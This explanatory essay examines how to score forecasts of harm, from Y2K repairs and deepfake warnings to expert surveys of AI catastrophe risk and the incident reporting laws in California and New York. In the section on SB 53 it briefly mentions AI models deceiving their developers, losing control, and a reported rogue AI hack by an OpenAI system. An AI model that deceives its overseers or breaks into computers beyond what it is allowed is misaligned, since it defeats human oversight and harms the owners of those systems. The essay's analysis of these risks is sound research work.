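The Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) compared places that had prepared with places that had not. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the issue. The United States and Australia planned to evacuate most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet these countries had few problems, as did small businesses and schools that had done little. The consulting firm Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice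 as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero.

The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, because Italy had done some work. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Spending per line is a rough way to adjust for how much technology a country used. Countries that started late also benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software patches went out worldwide, and Thomas says that automated tools eventually cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few cents. Quiggin replied that Australia could have waited for the patches too. That is a good argument for any one country, but if every country had waited, there would have been no patches.

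Tests of individual systems provide more direct evidence. In 1998 a Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. When the carmaker Chrysler tried the same at a factory, the security system stopped people from entering or leaving. Engineers at the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those had a fault.

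Harm also occurred where nobody had repaired the software. From January to May 2000, a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. As a result, 150 women received incorrect results from Down's syndrome screening, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*.

The repairs therefore prevented many separate failures, but the evidence that they prevented a general collapse is much weaker. Some of the most alarming predictions concerned chips built into machinery. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that experts had expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but tests in late 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. The senators still thought the spending was justified, given what they knew in 1998 and early 1999.

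Meneses offers no evidence about the 2020 election as direct as the test of the Swedish reactor. Such evidence could be a record of malicious deepfakes that Facebook blocked, or messages in which propagandists abandoned a plan because they feared exposure. The comparison between states has the same weakness as the one between countries, since Facebook's rules applied in all 50 states. But those rules can't explain the absence of deepfakes in 2018, because the rules didn't exist yet. On this evidence, the warnings deserve at most a small part of the credit for 2020.

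### Two forecasts instead of one

A forecaster can avoid much of this argument by stating in advance the chance of harm if people take a particular precaution and the chance if they don't. In the COVID-19 example, the forecaster would give a surge a 0% chance with distancing and a 100% chance without it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government decides.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome entirely through the precaution. A warning can also influence potential attackers directly, as when press coverage of GPT-2 led forum users to discuss misusing it. Governments may also take precautions mainly where they already expect trouble, so harm could be more common in places that took the precaution, even if it helped.

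A forecaster can give one probability of harm if people act on a warning and another if they don't, but only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone in 2019 gave deepfakes a 5% chance of disrupting the 2020 election if platforms banned them and a 15% chance if they did not. The platforms did act and no disruption followed, so the first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0025. The second gets no score because nobody can observe the 2020 election without the new rules. The forecaster could have said 90% instead of 15% without getting a worse score. A campaigner who wants a ban therefore has an incentive to exaggerate what would happen without one.

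*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes one solution, which is to choose partly at random. Forecasters then have a reason to be honest about every option, because any option might be chosen. But the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast, and few governments would leave an election unprotected to keep forecasters honest. A more practical approach is to ask the same two questions about many places. If 25 states pass a law and 25 do not, both kinds of forecast can be scored, but only one kind in each state.

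Researchers have begun to ask such questions about AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The researchers also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The answers can help a government decide which safeguards to adopt, but checking them could take a very long time, because even at 1.5% a year we would expect only one such epidemic in about 67 years.

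### When a small chance justifies a warning

Acting on a warning about an unlikely harm can pay even if the precaution only reduces the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a $1 billion loss, and a $10 million precaution would halve that chance. The expected loss is $50 million without the precaution and $25 million with it. Spending $10 million therefore saves $25 million on average, for a net gain of $15 million. In general, a precaution is worth taking if

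p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of harm, r is the share of that chance the precaution removes, L is the loss, and C is the cost of the precaution. With these figures, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 2%.

If 20 independent warnings each concern a harm with a 5% chance, the probability that none of the harms occurs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If people take a precaution every time that halves the chance of harm, the probability rises to about 60%. So even if none of the 20 harms occurs, that doesn't refute the warnings.

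The absence of all 20 harms is still weak evidence against the warnings. If the true chance of each harm were only 0.5%, there would be about a 90% chance that none occurred, about 2.5 times the chance if each were 5% likely. The difference matters because at 0.5% the $10 million precaution would save only $2.5 million on average. If each harm were 5% likely, it would take about 60 independent warnings before the chance that none occurred fell below 5%. Related warnings provide even less evidence. If 20 harms, each 5% likely, would all occur together or not at all, there is a 95% chance that none occurs.

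The rule applies to each precaution separately, and the answer can change with new evidence. Quiggin thought governments should have repaired the most important systems before 2000 and fixed the others if they failed. Once tests showed that few chips would fail, there was much less reason to keep checking them.

Officials had little incentive to economize. Quiggin pointed out that anyone who advised waiting risked blame if a system failed, but anyone who recommended a full repair could credit the repair if nothing happened. People who warn about AI can similarly credit their warnings when the harm doesn't appear.

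### The cost of too many warnings

C should also include the costs of the warnings themselves. In the example above, side effects costing more than $15 million would cancel the benefit of the precaution.

Even a warning that did some good can make later ones less credible. Thomas complains that people now cite the year 2000 bug as a reason to ignore experts on other dangers, such as climate change. He thinks they have drawn the wrong lesson, since the repairs prevented many failures.

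Warnings can also lead to badly aimed laws. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that further limits on AI-generated speech in elections might violate the First Amendment while doing little to reduce the threat. It favors better cyber defenses for election offices and more voter education. The deepfake provisions in the federal law of 2019 dealt with foreign governments and elections, although most deepfakes were pornographic.

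Finally, warnings can add to the liar's dividend. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that the public had been hearing for months about a coming surge of AI deception when people dismissed the photographs of Kamala Harris's airport crowd as fake. A viral claim held that the photographs were fake because the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it. The warnings may have made that claim easier to believe.

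## What should the record change in today's risk forecasts?

Most harm predictions from 2015 to 2020 did not include a probability. Some of today's forecasts do, so we can check those for the old mistakes before their deadlines pass. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains a good set to examine, drawn from a survey of 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk.

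### How the experts reached their numbers

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

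For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by late 2030. Harm was catastrophic if more than 1 million people died or losses reached $100 billion. The scale covered ten types of harm, and MIT FutureTech told experts in its full definitions to use the highest level reached in any of them, so a risk that killed nobody could still count as catastrophic if it led to a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy".

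The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts, which the researchers deliberately did not specify. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
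|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment, and none fell below 5%.

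The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, but only 163 of them took part, and some of the other panelists nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues also note that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters.

### Eighteen catastrophes or one?

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9^18, or 15%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Adding the other six risks at 5% each would raise this to 89%, and using the table's figures for the five risks it lists would raise it to 93%. Even using the figures with mitigations, the chance would still be about 80%.

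Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they did not ask about the risks jointly, and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Some of the categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers would probably cause harm by worsening another risk on the list.

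If all 24 risks led to the same catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be the highest single figure, 21.5%. The true chance is presumably between that and 93%. In an invented example, AI has a 25% chance of developing in a fast and badly controlled way. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 34% chance of becoming a catastrophe; otherwise, each has a 2% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 48%.

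Even 21.5% is high compared with another current forecast. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a catastrophe with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. The questions may explain part of the difference, since LEAP asked about a single event and the Delphi study also counted gradual and intangible harm.

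### Scoring the study in 2030

The obvious test is to wait until late 2030, record which risks became catastrophes, and calculate a Brier score. The table compares the experts with an imaginary forecaster who gave every risk a 1% chance. For the experts, it uses the published figures for the top five risks, 10% for the next 13 and 5% for the rest. It assumes that any catastrophes come from the risks given a 10% chance.

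| Catastrophes by 2030 | Experts' Brier score | Score for always saying 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.123 |

Lower scores are better, so the experts would win only if at least two of the risks became catastrophes. If none did, that would count against their forecasts, but how strongly depends on how much the risks overlap. If the risks are independent, the experts' figures imply only about a 7% chance of no catastrophe, compared with 52% in the invented example above.

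A judge would first have to decide whether many small losses can be added together, because the question doesn't specify. In LEAP's slow-progress scenario, the median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026, and more in later years. The total would exceed $100 billion by 2030, but complaints that mentioned AI made up only about 4% of losses in 2025. Judges could disagree about whether this is a catastrophe or a small part of an old problem.

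The scale also has no category for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion. If governments adopt strong new measures, the business-as-usual forecasts will never be tested. The judge might have to decide whether California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, was such a measure.

Scoring all five levels would be more informative than scoring only catastrophes. For each risk, a judge could calculate one Brier score for "at least minor", another for "at least substantial", and so on, then average them. Some of these outcomes may already be known. Americans reported losing $893 million in 2025 in complaints that mentioned AI, which would make fraud "severe" if losses from separate cases are added together. The data are public, so someone could set the scoring rules now, before the outcomes influence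 them.

### Should past errors lower today's numbers?

The record is a reason to discount these forecasts. Many people who predicted harm between 2015 and 2020 were also specialists with no track record of scored forecasts. They were often right that AI would become capable of something but wrong about how soon people would use it to do damage. The experts in the Delphi study gave one number covering capability, use and damage, so they could easily have made the same mistake.

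Nobody can calculate how much to discount today's forecasts, because so few of the old predictions had probabilities. Even a large discount would leave a serious risk. If all 18 figures were five times too high, each risk would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would still be about 30% if the risks were independent. The case for a discount would weaken if harms with good statistics, such as cybercrime, grew as fast as forecasters now expect. LEAP's median forecasts for cybercrime losses in 2026 are $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025.

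Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from comparable cases, such as drivers in the same city. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable cases and no reliable theory, so they have to guess. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

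A good track record wouldn't solve the problem, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. When the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two forecasters differ on only about one event in 100, and the second forecaster's expected score is higher by less than one millionth on average. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better.

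That number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both predicted the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and the better forecaster would probably be ahead after about 80,000 events. About 800 would be enough if all of them had true probabilities below 1%, but nobody has even that many independent forecasts of AI disasters.

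One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. The reader also thought that policies should work well whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Their position would be weaker if the frequency of small AI incidents turned out to reliably predict the frequency of large ones.

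Their objection applies less directly to the Delphi study, because hurricanes and financial crises have caused losses above $100 billion. But it does apply to how Saeri and colleagues use the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks they cite for this are about dams. Engineers can study past dam failures and calculate the load on a wall, while the 10% figure is an average of opinions, which they acknowledge nobody has calibrated against real frequencies.

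The best argument against discounting today's forecasts is that the old misses mostly concerned weak systems. GPT-2 needed close supervision to write a convincing message, whereas leading models in 2026 can find unknown software flaws by themselves. How people used GPT-2 may reveal little about how they will use these models. Several harms also arrived late, including four of the eight scenarios from the 2018 report on malicious use. Someone who lowered the probability of AI-driven hacking in 2023 because it had not yet appeared would have done better to predict a later date. But this defense needs a deadline too. If powerful models are widely available and the damage in 2031 still follows the trend from before they existed, weak systems will no longer explain why the forecasts missed.

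Defenders can also argue, correctly, that ordinary harms such as fraud reveal little about the likelihood of a rare catastrophe that kills a million people. But this makes high estimates as hard to support as low ones, and in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions did not track their views on long-run risk. The argument would also be weaker if large disasters usually follow smaller ones. Some LEAP respondents expected smaller events to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, many years without even a 50-death event should lower the estimated probability of a million deaths.

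The record therefore gives more support for moving some forecast dates later than for dividing every probability by the same number. It is most useful for harms that depend on employers, voters or armies changing their behavior, and least useful for extinction. Many decisions can be made without settling the dispute, because a cheap enough precaution is worthwhile whether the chance of a $100 billion loss is 10% or 2%.

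### Rewriting a warning

A security expert who warns that "AI scams will soon cause devastating losses" could make the warning scoreable by starting with a number that someone already publishes, such as the losses in FBI complaints that mention AI. Those losses were $893 million in 2025.

The next step is to choose a threshold that would surprise somebody. LEAP's median forecasts for all reported cybercrime losses in 2028 are $35 billion with slow AI progress and $50 billion with rapid progress. If complaints that mention AI kept their 4% share of losses, the slow forecast would imply about $1.5 billion. A threshold of $5 billion would require the share to rise to 14% in the slow scenario or 10% in the rapid one, which would be a real change. The finished forecast might look like this, with an invented probability:

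| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in complaints that mention AI |
| Threshold | At least $5 billion |
| Period | Calendar year 2028 |
| Source | The center's annual report for 2028, if published by the end of 2029 |
| If the source changes | No score, unless the FBI publishes a comparable total |
| Probability | 30% |

The Brier score is 0.49 if losses reach $5 billion and 0.09 if they don't. A second forecast could cover the number of complaints. There were 22,364 in 2025, with an average loss of about $40,000. If complaints rose as expected but losses did not, the expert would know they had misjudged the damage rather than how often criminals used AI.

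The rewritten forecast is narrower than the warning because it leaves out victims in other countries and people who never complain. The total could also rise simply because more victims suspect AI. The expert might therefore add a forecast based on a different source. Harms such as a loss of trust in news are harder to reduce to one statistic. For these, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group of people who agree to judge the outcome. The expert should still name the members and state their instructions in advance.

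Exact wording can exclude an event that seems close to the forecast, but it leaves little room to dispute the result. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the company had already released them.

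### Panels and markets

Several groups now ask about harm from AI with a threshold and a date:

| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | End of 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | The same | End of 2050 | 70% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | An AI malfunction kills 100 people or costs $1 billion | Before 2032 | 80% |
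| Metaculus, October 2025 | An AI malfunction kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion | Before 2032 | 40% |
| Manifold | AI is blamed for 1,000 deaths | End of 2035 | 73% |

These forecasts are hard to reconcile, and at least one of the groups is probably badly wrong. An event that met the higher threshold on Metaculus would almost certainly meet LEAP's. Yet Metaculus users gave such an event a 40% chance by the end of 2031, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of meeting their lower threshold by 2031. The Metaculus question is also narrower in one way, since according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster* it requires an AI system to behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that someone deliberately caused with AI would not count.

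The questions also use different tests of causation. An official report or a major news organization can settle Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, but blame can be mistaken, and the 73% probability comes from a small play-money market. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* requires AI to be the primary cause, which is closer to what most people want to know but leaves judges more room to disagree.

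A reader of *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post about the Delphi study, wondered whether experts would have given similar probabilities for catastrophes from any cause. If so, AI might only be involved in disasters that would have happened anyway. LEAP asked about catastrophes caused by AI and about those from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 15% chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes only about 30% of the total risk to AI. Asking both questions shows how much risk forecasters think AI adds.

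LEAP will survey the same panel repeatedly for three years, which will show how its members respond to events. Its first report wrongly presented the share of panelists whom respondents expected to choose a scenario as the probability of that scenario. A forecast that 23% of a panel will call progress "rapid" does not mean that rapid progress has a 23% chance. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

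### Incident reports as outcomes

Forecasts about accidents at AI companies need a source of outcome data that doesn't depend on journalists, whose changing interests distort the incident databases. New state laws could provide one. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

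From January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary. A forecaster could therefore ask how many critical safety incidents California will count in 2027 and score the answer about a year later.

However, the definition covers few kinds of harm. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it includes stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone could easily fall outside all these categories.

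Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hack by an OpenAI system. Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). If those rules widen the definition of a covered incident, the number of incidents counted could rise without any change in how AI systems behave, so forecasters should specify which version of the definition they are using.

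The public will also see little detail. The summaries will be anonymous, and the state must leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or threaten security. The law exempts the underlying reports from California's public records act, according to LexBlog. Crowell's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* says reporting is voluntary for less advanced models, although these may cause much of the everyday harm. A total of three incidents could mean three deceptive models in a laboratory or three fatal accidents. Forecasters would learn much more if the state published separate counts for incidents that injured someone and incidents that only revealed a danger.

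New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California law and a similar one in Illinois. A second state gives companies another reason to report, but the states' counts can't be added together because both may include the same incident. If California counted 20 incidents and New York 15, the total could be from 20 to 35, and anonymous summaries would not show how many were counted twice. The states could solve this by giving each incident a shared number that doesn't identify the company.
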